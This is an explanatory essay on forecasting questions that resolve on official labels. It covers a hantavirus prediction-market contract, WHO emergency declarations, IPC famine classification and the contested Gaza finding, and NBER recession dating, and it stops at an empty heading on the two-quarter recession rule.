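# Forecasting questions that resolve on official declarations: famine, recession and pandemic labels, and what they mean for AI evaluation

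## What is a question that resolves on a declaration?

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability. Someone later marks it Yes or No using its resolution criteria, which are written rules that specify what counts as Yes, the deadline, and the source that settles the answer. In a measurement question, the criteria point to a published number, such as a growth rate or a case count. A declaration question resolves on whether an institution, called the declaring body, issues a stated label. Examples are whether the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international health emergency and whether a committee of economists announces a recession. The label and the event behind it usually occur together, but they are separate facts whose probabilities can differ widely.

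### The hantavirus contract

On 2 May 2026 the United Kingdom notified the WHO of severe respiratory illness aboard the MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship. In its notice of 8 May the WHO (2026) counted eight cases and three deaths. The cause was Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people, mostly through close and prolonged contact. In the notice the WHO repeatedly called the event an outbreak and rated the risk as moderate for the ship and low for the world. A day earlier the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had called it "a serious incident" in a briefing that the WHO (2026) summarised for the press.

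On 11 May a contract titled "Hantavirus outbreak by June 30?" opened on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in future events. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so traders read a price of 9 cents as a probability of 9%. Someone who had seen only the title and the news would have bought Yes at almost any price, yet the contract stood at 9% soon after it opened and at 1.7% on 3 June. ClearMarket's *Hantavirus outbreak by June 30?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks such markets, lists total trading of about $63,000 as of 3 June.

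Polymarket's *Hantavirus outbreak by June 30?* (2026) resolves Yes only if the WHO declares hantavirus a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a legal status under the International Health Regulations, by 11:59 PM Eastern Time on 30 June. Under its rules, "other designations will not be considered", and even 800 cases would not have been enough without that declaration. These rules explain the price, but the summary on Polymarket's own page described it as the "probability of no hantavirus outbreak by June 30" and gave the case and death counts in the same sentence.

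The WHO did declare a PHEIC that month, but for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, according to WHO's *Headlines* (2026) for 17 May. A day later, the agency was still coordinating the hantavirus response as the Hondius reached the Netherlands, UN Geneva (2026) reported. The hantavirus outbreak came to 13 cases and three deaths. The WHO announced on 2 July that it was contained, in *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026). The contract on an "outbreak by June 30" had reached its deadline two days earlier, and its rules imply a No.

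Traders could bet on other labels for the same virus. A Polymarket contract on whether the WHO would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 drew nearly $3 million within four days, according to Mother Jones' *Polymarket’s Hot New Bet* (2026). Its price touched 19% in early May and was down to 5% by 1 June, the date of the article republished as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange for event contracts, then had a PHEIC at any time in 2026 at 7%. So at the start of June, prices for the same virus were 1.7%, 5% and 7%, depending on the label and the deadline. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, warned in the same article that a price may reflect only "short-term sentiment or the way a contract happens to be written".

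### Platforms, resolvers and scores

Polymarket and Kalshi are markets. Metaculus is a forecasting site where users state probabilities directly instead of trading shares, and the site combines these into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that grew out of research tournaments led by the political scientist Philip Tetlock.

Each platform needs a resolver to apply the criteria and mark the answer. The resolver can be a person, a company, a vote or a program. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions. Kalshi settles its own contracts. On Polymarket, an approved user proposes an answer through a system called UMA. The answer stands unless someone disputes it, in which case holders of UMA's token can vote.

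Metaculus describes resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract" and follows their wording wherever it can, so that two careful readers don't end up forecasting different things. Its administrators mark a question Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question proved false. It scores no forecasts on questions that are marked Ambiguous or annulled.

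For questions that do resolve, a common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Take two forecasters on the hantavirus contract, and suppose it resolved No:

- One read the rules and answered 2%: (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004.
- The other read the news and answered 95%: (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025.

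The second forecaster was right that there was an outbreak but scored far worse than someone who answers 50% to every question and so always scores 0.25.

If a question has probability p of resolving Yes and a forecaster answers q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so reporting an honest probability gives the best expected score. On a declaration question, p is the probability of the label, so that is the best forecast, whatever the question's title suggests.

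Calibration is a related test that also compares forecasts with resolved answers. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the things they give a 10% chance come true, about 70% of those they give 70%, and so on. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on a long run of PHEIC questions by knowing the WHO's habits, while knowing very little about viruses.

### From the event to the answer

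After an event happens, people collect data on it, the declaring body makes a determination and announces it, and the platform resolves the question based on the announcement. Each step takes time and can fail. The delay between the event and the official announcement is the declaration lag.

The first patient in the hantavirus cluster on the Hondius fell ill on 6 April and died on board on 11 April, and nobody ran a microbiological test on him. The WHO heard of the cluster three weeks after his death. A question about hantavirus deaths in April would have resolved incorrectly if it had relied on the reports available at the end of that month.

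Once the declaring body has data, it still has to judge them. It may want more evidence, decide that a serious event does not meet its criteria, or make a mistake. The WHO's low estimate of the global risk from hantavirus held up, since all the confirmed cases were people who had travelled on the ship. A forecaster in May had to predict both how the virus would spread and how the WHO would assess the risk.

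A determination can also stay private. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. The department told the exchange, Tradesports, that it would not do so because the specifics were a matter of national security. The contract resolved No, although the department presumably knew what had happened.

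Finally, the platform has to decide whether a declaration meets the question's terms. The hantavirus deadline of 11:59 PM Eastern Time on 30 June was 5:59 AM on 1 July in Geneva, where the WHO is based, so a determination dated 1 July could in principle have met the June deadline. Polymarket's rules name official WHO information as the primary source and add that "a consensus of credible reporting may also be used", which leaves the resolver a choice if the two disagree. ClearMarket gave the contract a C for clarity, partly because Polymarket had left the separate resolution source field empty.

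Most declaration questions resolve No if there is no declaration by the deadline, so missing data, a postponed meeting and a withheld announcement all make a No more likely. A No may mean that the event did not happen, or only that nobody with the authority to declare it had done so by then.

### What the declaring body does when it issues a label

Some official labels create the status they name, while others describe conditions that already exist. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) exists only once the Director-General of the World Health Organization determines that it does, however many people are ill. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, judges when a recession began and announces it months later. The downturn would have done the same harm without the announcement. A famine classification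 applies numerical thresholds for hunger, malnutrition and deaths, and expert reviewers check the result.

In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin sorted utterances by what a speaker does in making them. A verdictive delivers a finding based on evidence, as a jury or an umpire does. An exercitive uses a power to decide that something is to be so, as in appointing, vetoing or pardoning. Austin saw that an official verdict does a little of both. An umpire who gives a batsman out makes him out, by virtue of the office, yet the ruling "still purports to be correct or incorrect". People usually speak of "declaring" a PHEIC, which suggests an exercitive, since Austin lists "declare open" and "proclaim" there. The WHO's verb for Ebola was "determined", which suggests a verdictive. Both fit, because the Regulations give the Director-General the power to create the status and also contain criteria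 for when to use it.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle looks at whether an utterance's words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. If both lists say bacon but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper can't correct his that way. Assertions work like the detective's list. Declarations, in Searle's theory, bring about the state of affairs they describe. Tieffenbach, in a paper on Searle's account of institutions, describes them as utterances in which saying something is doing it. Searle also allowed for a mixture, where an institution issues a factual claim with the force of a declaration so that argument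 can stop and the next steps can begin.

On this reading, the NBER committee and the famine reviewers make assertions about facts that already exist, and their mistakes don't change those facts. A PHEIC determination is mixed, because it makes a claim about the facts and also creates the status it announces. The distinction tells a forecaster what evidence could show that a resolution was wrong. Later data can show that the economy shrank before any committee noticed, but they can't show that there was a PHEIC in June if nobody had determined one, though they might show that there should have been.

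The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), used a game to work through the same problem. Players can keep score for themselves by applying the scoring rule. Once the game has an official scorer, the scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong, because the rule still exists and the scorer can misapply it. If scorers ignored the rule often enough, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Hart also insisted that a player who states the score is not predicting what the scorer will say. In the same way, someone who said "there is a hantavirus outbreak" was describing the ship, while someone who bet on the Polymarket contract was making a prediction about an official. A declaration question has two scorers, because the declaring body makes the final decision on the label and the resolver makes the final decision on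 the question.

### Why question writers like declarations

Official declarations are a practical way to resolve questions because they are public and dated, so anyone can check the outcome quickly and forecasters have little room to dispute it. For example, Metaculus asked when the WHO would next declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and the question resolved to 23 July 2022, the day the WHO declared one.

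A question that doesn't resolve on a declaration can be hard to settle. Gil describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant". The two sides had to appoint an arbiter, who remained unsure of the ruling after giving it. Resolving on a declaration follows Metaculus's advice to question writers, which Gil quotes, to leave little room for discretion and use authoritative sources where possible.

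Gil calls a question like the restaurant bet ambiguous. He distinguishes this from misalignment, where the criteria are clear but miss what the person asking cares about. Tightening the criteria to fix ambiguity can cause misalignment, because it removes the arbiter's latitude to follow the spirit of the question. Gil accepts proxies that are reliable enough. A contract on an election can safely resolve on press reports, because they nearly always agree with the result.

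Misalignment between the declaration and the event harms different people depending on who notices it. In the missile case, forecasters had predicted the launch itself, so the person asking got useful information and the forecasters took the loss. When forecasters see the gap coming, they forecast the label instead, and whoever wanted to know about the event gets a less useful answer. The hantavirus contract's title could mislead someone who read only "Hantavirus outbreak by June 30?" and the "9% chance" beneath it, but not traders who had read the rules.

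## How is a famine classified, and who declares it?

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and research institutes that grades hunger on a five-phase scale. Specialists developed the scale during a food emergency in Somalia in 2004, and more than 30 countries now use it. The highest grade for an area is Phase 5, Famine. News reports often call a Phase 5 classification a "famine declaration", but the IPC says that it only classifies famines and that governments and international agencies declare them. It doesn't name an official who must do so, whereas only the WHO Director-General can determine a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A question about whether "the UN" will declare a famine therefore has published numbers to draw on, but there is no agreed body to make the declaration.

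### The three thresholds

Phase 5 applies to households and to areas, under different names. A household in Catastrophe has an extreme lack of food and has run out of ways to cope. An area is in Famine only if it passes three thresholds, which the IPC (2024) gives in its fact sheet:

- **Food:** at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- **Child malnutrition:** at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
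- **Deaths:** at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. Analysts can also use the rate among children under five, where the threshold is 4 in every 10,000.

In a population of one million, the general death threshold means 200 deaths a day. Deaths from violence don't count.

People can be in Phase 5 even if their area is not in Famine. In May 2026 the IPC counted 135,000 people in Phase 5 in Sudan, according to Associated Press' *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026). The UN agencies that announced the analysis titled their release *Risk of Famine persists* (WFP, FAO and UNICEF, 2026). A question that asks only whether anyone will be in Phase 5 could resolve Yes long before one that asks about Famine.

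Analysts measure child malnutrition in two ways. The 30% threshold applies to a child's weight relative to height, which requires a proper survey. Where nobody can run one, health workers measure upper-arm circumference and count children below 125 mm. This method often identifies fewer children, so its threshold is 15%. A result above 15% can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, and analysts decide between them using other evidence, such as disease, food supply and the usual relationship between the two measures in that region.

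### From working group to review committee

A technical working group in the country, made up of analysts from the government, UN agencies and aid organisations, first reviews the evidence and tries to agree on a phase. A classification can involve up to 100 analysts, according to Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*. If the group finds a famine or cannot agree whether there is one, the case goes to the Famine Review Committee, a small panel of independent specialists in food security, nutrition and mortality. The IPC's central office or one of its partner organisations can also request a review.

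A preparation team examines the analysis and lists the problems for the committee, which decides whether the proposed classification is plausible. The committee sends its conclusions to the working group, the IPC's steering committee and the national government. The working group can adjust its analysis before publication. The review usually takes two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)*. FEWS NET, a famine early warning network that the US government's aid agency set up in 1985, follows the same protocols.

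Analysts rarely have good data on all three thresholds, and they use different labels depending on the evidence and the period:

| Label | Period | What analysts need | Famine classification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine with solid evidence | Now | Clear evidence on all three thresholds | Yes |
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Now | Clear evidence on two thresholds, and a judgement that the area has probably passed the third | Yes |
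| Famine projection | Coming months | Famine is the most likely scenario | Yes, for the future period |
| Risk of Famine | Coming months | Famine is a realistic possibility but not the most likely scenario | No |
| IPC alert | Now | New evidence of a worsening crisis | No |

Until 2022 the IPC used "Famine likely" for what it now calls reasonable evidence. FEWS NET uses the label "Risk of Famine" only when the likelihood of famine is "moderate", according to its *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)*. It makes no statement when the likelihood is low and issues a projection when it is high.

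The IPC's fact sheet listed four confirmed famines in the 15 years to October 2024: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. It also listed projections of famine in Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Gaza in 2024, none of which had been followed by a confirmed famine by then. The review committee has since argued that a projection that prompts action and so prevents a famine is effective and should not count as inaccurate. This makes sense for aid workers, but it makes projections hard to score, because a wrong projection and a successful warning both end without a famine.

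### The Gaza classification of August 2025

In summer 2025 the analysts working on Gaza could not agree how to classify North Gaza and Gaza Governorate, which contains Gaza City. The IPC convened the review committee on 4 August, for the fifth time since the war began. On 22 August the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) reported that Gaza Governorate had been in Famine, with reasonable evidence, between 1 July and 15 August.

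The analysts estimated that 30% of households were in Catastrophe, above the 20% threshold for food. Nobody had been able to run a weight-for-height survey of children, so the committee assessed malnutrition using arm measurements from clinics and feeding programmes. The share of children malnourished by this measure had passed 15% and was doubling about every four weeks.

The committee had no direct evidence on deaths. Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August, and the daily average had risen to six. The committee argued that many more went unrecorded, because people died at home or because doctors gave another cause, such as an injury that a starving patient had not recovered from. It inferred from this and the rise in malnutrition that deaths had passed the threshold.

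The committee expected Famine in two more governorates, Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, by the end of September. It judged conditions in North Gaza "similar or worse" than in Gaza Governorate, which it had classified as in Famine, but recommended leaving North Gaza unclassified because there was too little evidence on the people there. A question about a famine classification in North Gaza would therefore have resolved No on that report.

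### Who declares a famine?

In NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025), Tim Hoffine, a deputy chief at FEWS NET, says that neither his organisation nor the IPC officially declares a famine. He says this is up to government institutions, the UN's "upper leadership" and other high-level representatives. But the same article opens by reporting that the IPC had "formally declared" famine in Gaza.

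Accounts differ on who those representatives are. According to CSIS's *Conflict, Hunger, and Famine in Sudan*, a formal declaration must come from an independent state or an international body such as the UN. Save the Children's *10 things you need to know about famine* says that the affected country's government and UN agencies generally decide together. The difference matters when the government disagrees. In July 2024 the review committee found that famine was plausibly under way in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur. Sudan's government denied that there was a famine, so a rule requiring its agreement would have prevented a declaration.

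The people who classify famines have also used "declare" both ways. In FAO's *Q&A with Nicholas Haan, Global Manager of the IPC*, an undated interview about a crisis in the Horn of Africa, Haan said it was up to the analysts "to make such a declaration using the IPC process". He later sat on the committee that reviewed Gaza in 2025. FEWS NET's guide to the review process describes the conditions under which a famine can be "declared".

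The World Peace Foundation's *On the Significance of the Declaration of Famine in South Sudan* calls declaring famine "a political act" backed by serious data. Leaving that act to officials gives the analysts who provide the data a better chance of staying out of the politics. But an official declaration works badly as a resolution criterion, because UN officials may just refer to "the famine" after an IPC report, without a ceremony or document that anyone could identify as the declaration.

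### The Good Judgment Open question

On 9 May 2025, Good Judgment Open asked whether the UN would "officially declare" a famine in any part of the Gaza Strip before 15 November. Under the question's rules, reports of famine conditions without a UN declaration would not count.

Three days after the IPC report came out on 22 August, the administrators of Good Judgment Open posted a note on the page for its question *Will the UN officially declare that a famine exists* (2025). They wrote that they were aware of the report, but the BBC had noted that the IPC cannot officially declare a famine. They would therefore keep the question open while they watched developments.

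The administrators then contacted the office of the UN Secretary-General's spokesperson and concluded that the IPC report and the later statements by the Secretary-General and other UN bodies on 22 August "were an official declaration". They resolved the question Yes and backdated its close to that day.

On 22 August the UN treated the famine as a fact. Statements published that day by the United Nations (2025) refer to "this man-made famine", and a statement at the UN Geneva (2025) press briefing listed the Israeli government's actions as "drivers of this famine". The administrators had this evidence when they wrote their note, or could easily have found it. They changed their minds because of an office's view of whether the UN's words amounted to a declaration. Their final reading was reasonable, but someone who had followed the rules closely could just as reasonably have expected No.

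The crowd's final forecast was 78% Yes, from 41 forecasters, which gives a Brier score of (0.78 − 1)² = 0.0484. If the question had resolved No, the same forecast would have scored 0.6084, more than twelve times worse. The listed closing time was the evening of 22 August, so some of the forecasters may already have read the IPC report.

Good Judgment Open began asking about UN famine declarations in 2017, with *Will the UN declare a famine in any part of Somalia*. It later asked *Will the UN declare that a famine exists* about East Africa (2020), Afghanistan (2022), the Horn of Africa (2022), Yemen and the Horn (2023) and Gaza (2024).

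| Place | Period of the question | Forecasters | Final crowd forecast of Yes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | August to December 2017 | 148 | 0% | No |
| Five East African countries | March to December 2020 | 131 | 0% | No |
| Afghanistan | January to December 2022 | 137 | 13% | No |
| Horn of Africa | June 2022 to March 2023 | 264 | 20% | No |
| Yemen or Horn of Africa | April to December 2023 | 45 | 11% | No |
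| Gaza Strip | September to December 2024 | 53 | 1% | No |
| Gaza Strip | May to November 2025 | 41 | 78% | Yes |

Someone who had answered 0% every time would have had a perfect score for eight years, through the first six questions, and then the worst possible score on the last, for an average of 0.143. The crowd's final forecasts scored 0.017 on average, which somewhat overstates its skill, since a No is easy to predict in the last days before a deadline.

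### The dispute over the Gaza finding

Israel's foreign ministry rejected the finding on the day it appeared. The ministry said the IPC had cut its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% "for this report only" (JURIST, *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access*, 2025). The IPC told The JC that this was "completely false". Alex de Waal, director of the World Peace Foundation, also said the thresholds had not changed (Thomas, *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*). The ministry's claim is wrong, because the committee had used the 15% arm-measurement threshold in every Gaza review since March 2024. Four of its five reviews did not lead to a Phase 5 finding on malnutrition.

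*Politics Disguised as Science* (COGAT and Israel's Foreign Ministry, 2025) made a better criticism, about how the committee had chosen 15%. The committee had relied on surveys from the Middle East in which weight-for-height measurements found about 1.9 times as much malnutrition as arm measurements, and 30% divided by 1.9 is about 16%. The ministry and COGAT, the Israeli body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, calculated a ratio of about 1.3 from the same data, which would put the cut-off near 23%. The committee later acknowledged that different methods of calculating the ratio give somewhat different results, but it stood by 1.9.

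Gaza Governorate had only recently passed 15%, so a cut-off of 23% would probably have changed the finding for July. The difference might not have lasted long, because if malnutrition really was doubling every four weeks, it would have risen from 15% to 23% in about two and a half weeks.

The Israeli critique also disputed that trend. The full July data covered more than 15,700 children and showed 12.2% malnourished, below the threshold. The committee had looked at each half of the month separately and found a steep rise. Its annex gave figures for only about 7,500 children, but the IPC said on 30 August that the analysis had used a larger dataset received on 12 August. The committee explained that the database changes almost daily and that half-month figures show rapid change better. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not have reproduced the result from the annex. The critique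 also accused the committee of favouring the higher of two July food surveys, which put the share of households with extreme food shortages at 36% and 12%, on either side of the threshold for that measure.

The weakest part of the finding was the evidence on deaths. *The Fine Print of the Famine Declaration in Gaza* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, applied the death threshold to the 937,000 people in Gaza Governorate and got a threshold of 187 deaths a day. It put recorded deaths from hunger at about one a day and called the "reasonable evidence" rule a "mile-wide loophole". Even the committee's own figure of six a day, for the whole Gaza Strip, was about a thirtieth of that threshold. The paper's alternative figure of 374 children a day is wrong because it applies the rate for children under five to people of all ages.

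The IPC told Fox News that analysts had clear evidence on food and malnutrition and had judged from the broader evidence that deaths had probably passed the threshold. The rules allow this kind of judgment. The committee also admitted that no survey adequately covered the six weeks in question, so neither side could show how many people were dying. The critics treated the record of deaths as nearly complete, while the committee assumed that most deaths went unrecorded. Someone forecasting the label had to predict which assumption the committee would make.

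FDD also argued that two participants in the review, Andrew Seal and Zeina Jamaluddine, should have recused themselves because of their public positions on the war, and noted that the committee has no recusal procedure. The members' impartiality matters because the committee has a lot of discretion when data are incomplete.

### Did the IPC withdraw the finding?

On 19 December 2025 the committee published *Additional considerations from the Famine Review Committee relating to Gaza analyses* (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2025), a statement about its August analysis. The committee reaffirmed that famine conditions had existed in Gaza Governorate from July to mid-August, and added that all classifications and projections since December 2023 "remain as originally published".

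*Rethinking current famine classification*, a comment in *The Lancet* by De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, says that the declaration "was retracted in mid-December, 2025". That is incorrect if it refers to the August finding. The committee did say in December that the "risk of Famine" persisted, a term the IPC uses when famine is not the most likely scenario, and that more supplies had begun to enter Gaza in early August. But a finding about July and August can stand after conditions improve, just as a recession still counts as one after it ends. A question on whether the IPC would "retract" its finding should have resolved No, though a resolver who relied on the *Lancet* comment might have marked it Yes.

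The comment's main argument, which does not depend on that sentence, is that the death threshold misses some mass starvation, partly because it is the same everywhere. Before the war, Gaza had fewer than 0.1 deaths per 10,000 people per day, so its death rate had to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold of 2. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, where the normal death rate is higher, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough.

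They also argue that deaths come late in a famine. In the western Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below subsistence three months before deaths began to rise. During the hunger that followed, deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold, to 0.5 per 10,000 a day, far below the IPC's threshold of 4 for young children. They suggest indicators such as birthweight as an earlier signal, since birthweights fell by about 300 grams among babies whose mothers had gone hungry in late pregnancy.

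De Waal and FDD agree that the recorded deaths in Gaza were far below the threshold. FDD concludes that there was no good evidence of famine, while de Waal and colleagues conclude that the threshold is a poor test of it. A threshold based on the rise in deaths would catch more cases like the Dutch one, but it would require a reliable pre-crisis death rate for each area, and a given label would no longer correspond to the same number of deaths everywhere.

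### Missing data and blocked access

War and governments often prevent analysts from collecting the data they need. De Zwarte and colleagues warn that the thresholds give authorities a reason to restrict access, since a place without data is less likely to be classified as in famine. ENN's *Evidence, Analysis, and the Politics of Declaring Famine* argues that the system has few protections against failing to declare a real famine. Such a failure lowers the hit rate, and for people trying to save lives it may be a more serious error than a false declaration.

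Severe hunger often ends with a lesser label than famine, as it did in Yemen and in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia. Analysts found people in Phase 5 in Yemen in 2017 and 2022, and projected famine there in 2018, but the IPC has not confirmed a famine there. Tigray, which was at war, received a "risk of famine" statement in July 2021. Neither a Phase 5 population nor a risk statement would have resolved a question about a famine declaration to Yes.

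Experts can sometimes classify a famine despite missing data. In South Sudan in 2017, security problems and remote swamp islands kept researchers from surveying as many people as they wanted. According to *How to declare a famine*, the IPC acknowledged that the famine finding did not fully meet its minimum evidence requirements, and experts relied on professional judgement.

In Sudan, the gap between conditions and labels has lasted for years. In September 2025, after the Zamzam finding, the IPC classified Famine in the towns of El Fasher and Kadugli and identified a risk of famine in 20 other areas. *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* (IPC, 2026), published in February, reports that December surveys found acute malnutrition in 52.9% of children in Um Baru and 34% in Kernoi. Neither locality was among the 20 areas at risk. Both figures are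 based on weight-for-height, so the 30% threshold applies directly.

The IPC wrote in this alert that an alert "does not constitute a Famine classification", and UN News (2026) also reported this. The aid group IRC (2026) described the alert as "confirming" that the two localities had "famine-level malnutrition", which was accurate but easy to mistake for a finding of famine. A question about whether measured malnutrition was above 30% would have resolved Yes, while a question about whether Famine would be declared in the same place would have remained open.

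In the same alert, the review committee said that access restrictions had kept it from determining the current status of areas where it had projected famine or warned of a risk in December 2024. It still concluded that the available evidence "indicates that famine conditions are continuing".

The pattern repeated in October, when the IPC issued another alert. Surveys of two camps in South Darfur had found 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished, according to allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026). The IPC warned in *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026) that drought was affecting more than half of Sudan. In late November the World Food Programme was still describing a "risk of famine", according to allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026).

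### Political pressure and money

Jose Lopez, the IPC's global programme manager, told Devex that there is "always a level of politics" in the process and that the protocols exist to contain it. Five days after the Gaza finding, the head of Israel's foreign ministry demanded that the IPC retract its "fabricated report" (AFP, *Israel demands UN-backed monitor retract Gaza famine report*, 2025). The ministry also threatened to urge the IPC's donors to stop funding it unless the UN backed down (Freiberg, *Israel threatens to target UN hunger monitor's funding over 'fabricated' famine report*, 2025). A later section covers pressure from people with a financial stake in a label.

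Analysts also come under pressure to declare famines sooner. During Somalia's drought in 2022, many aid agencies wanted a declaration because they believed it would bring in money. Daniel Maxwell, Matthew Day and Peter Hailey tested that belief in a 2023 brief from Tufts University's Feinstein International Center, *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* They compared aid funding in the four months before and after 16 famine findings and warnings between 2011 and 2022.

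Funding rose after seven of them and fell after nine. The belief that declarations raise funding seems to come from Somalia in 2011, where funding went from $94 million to more than $1 billion. But at about the same time as that declaration, the US and other donors also found a way to send aid without breaking counter-terrorism rules. After the 2017 famine finding in South Sudan, funding rose from $343 million to $495 million, but the annual total barely changed. After the 2020 finding there, it fell from $249 million to $197 million.

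Funding for Somalia roughly tripled after a famine projection in 2017 and again after a "risk of famine" statement in 2022, but funding fell after the Tigray statement, from $737 million to $588 million.

The comparison can't prove that declarations have no effect, because it covers only 16 cases and there is no way to know what donors would have done otherwise. The data also leave out money that agencies moved within a country to the worst-hit area. Maxwell and Hailey also have a stake in the question, since both sat on the committee that reviewed Gaza. Still, the evidence gives little support to the claim that an official famine label reliably brings in money. The three authors oppose making the label easier to obtain, because it would "turn every 'emergency' into a 'famine-prevention emergency'". They want donors to act on warnings before anyone can confirm a famine.

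## How is a US recession dated, and why do recession questions use different rules?

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when US recessions begin and end, and economists, journalists and the government use its dates. The committee usually takes months to announce that a recession has begun, so many forecasting questions use a quicker test: two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces. The two tests usually agree, but they gave different answers for 2001 and 2022, so a question about either year could have resolved Yes or No depending on its rules.

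### The committee and its criteria

The NBER, a private body, published its first business cycle dates in 1929. In 1961 the US Department of Commerce began printing the dates in a monthly publication, without endorsing them, and the government has never compiled its own. The NBER's dating committee has existed in its present form since 1978. The NBER's president appoints specialists in macroeconomics and business cycles to the committee after consulting its chair and the NBER's board.

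NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A downturn has to meet the criteria of depth, diffusion and duration to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but NBER's dating committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread.

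The committee mainly uses six monthly indicators:

- personal income, adjusted for inflation and excluding government transfers
- jobs on company payrolls
- employment as measured by a survey of households
- consumer spending, adjusted for inflation
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for inflation
- industrial production

The committee's indicators have no fixed weights, and it can look at other data. It normally pays little attention to claims for unemployment insurance. But in March 2020, the monthly job surveys covered only the period around the 12th, before most of the layoffs, so the committee used the claims to see what happened later that month.

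The committee dates the peak, when economic activity was highest, and the trough, when it was lowest. A recession is the period between them, so it ends when the economy starts to grow again, even if conditions are still bad. The committee dated the end of the 2007–2009 recession to June 2009, but unemployment kept rising until October, and payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014.

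Two of the committee's conventions could mislead a question writer. The first month of a recession is the month after the peak, so if the peak were in December 2026, the recession would begin in January 2027. The committee also dates quarterly peaks separately, and these don't always match the monthly ones. For the pandemic recession, it put the monthly peak in February 2020 but the quarterly peak in the last quarter of 2019.

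### How long the announcements take

Since 1978 the committee has announced the start and end of six recessions. The lags below are in months.

| Peak | Announced | Lag | Trough | Announced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
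| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

The committee announces peaks an average of just over 7 months after they occur, and troughs 15 months after. The 1990 and 2020 recessions were over before the committee announced that they had begun, and the 2001 recession ended in the month of its announcement. In July 1981, the committee announced that the last recession had ended a year earlier, and the economy peaked again that same month.

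The committee waits until it has no doubt about a turning point and the usual data revisions have come in. It has not changed a date since 1978, though it says it would if it found a mistake. The NBER did change some earlier dates. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who led its early work on business cycles, wrote that they had dated the end of the 1937–38 recession to May 1938. Three important data series had pointed to May, but revisions later moved all three towards June or July. The NBER now dates the end of that recession to June 1938.

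The definition could also change. Romer and Romer (2019), in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, recount the 1938 case and show that the NBER's criteria have shifted throughout its history. Both were on the committee when they wrote the paper, and they suggested defining a recession by a rise in economic slack, the gap between what an economy produces and what it normally could. They also wanted statistical models to play a larger role, without removing judgment altogether. A forecast of whether the NBER will announce a recession in the 2030s therefore depends partly on which definition it will be using.

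### The two-quarter rule and the 2001 recession

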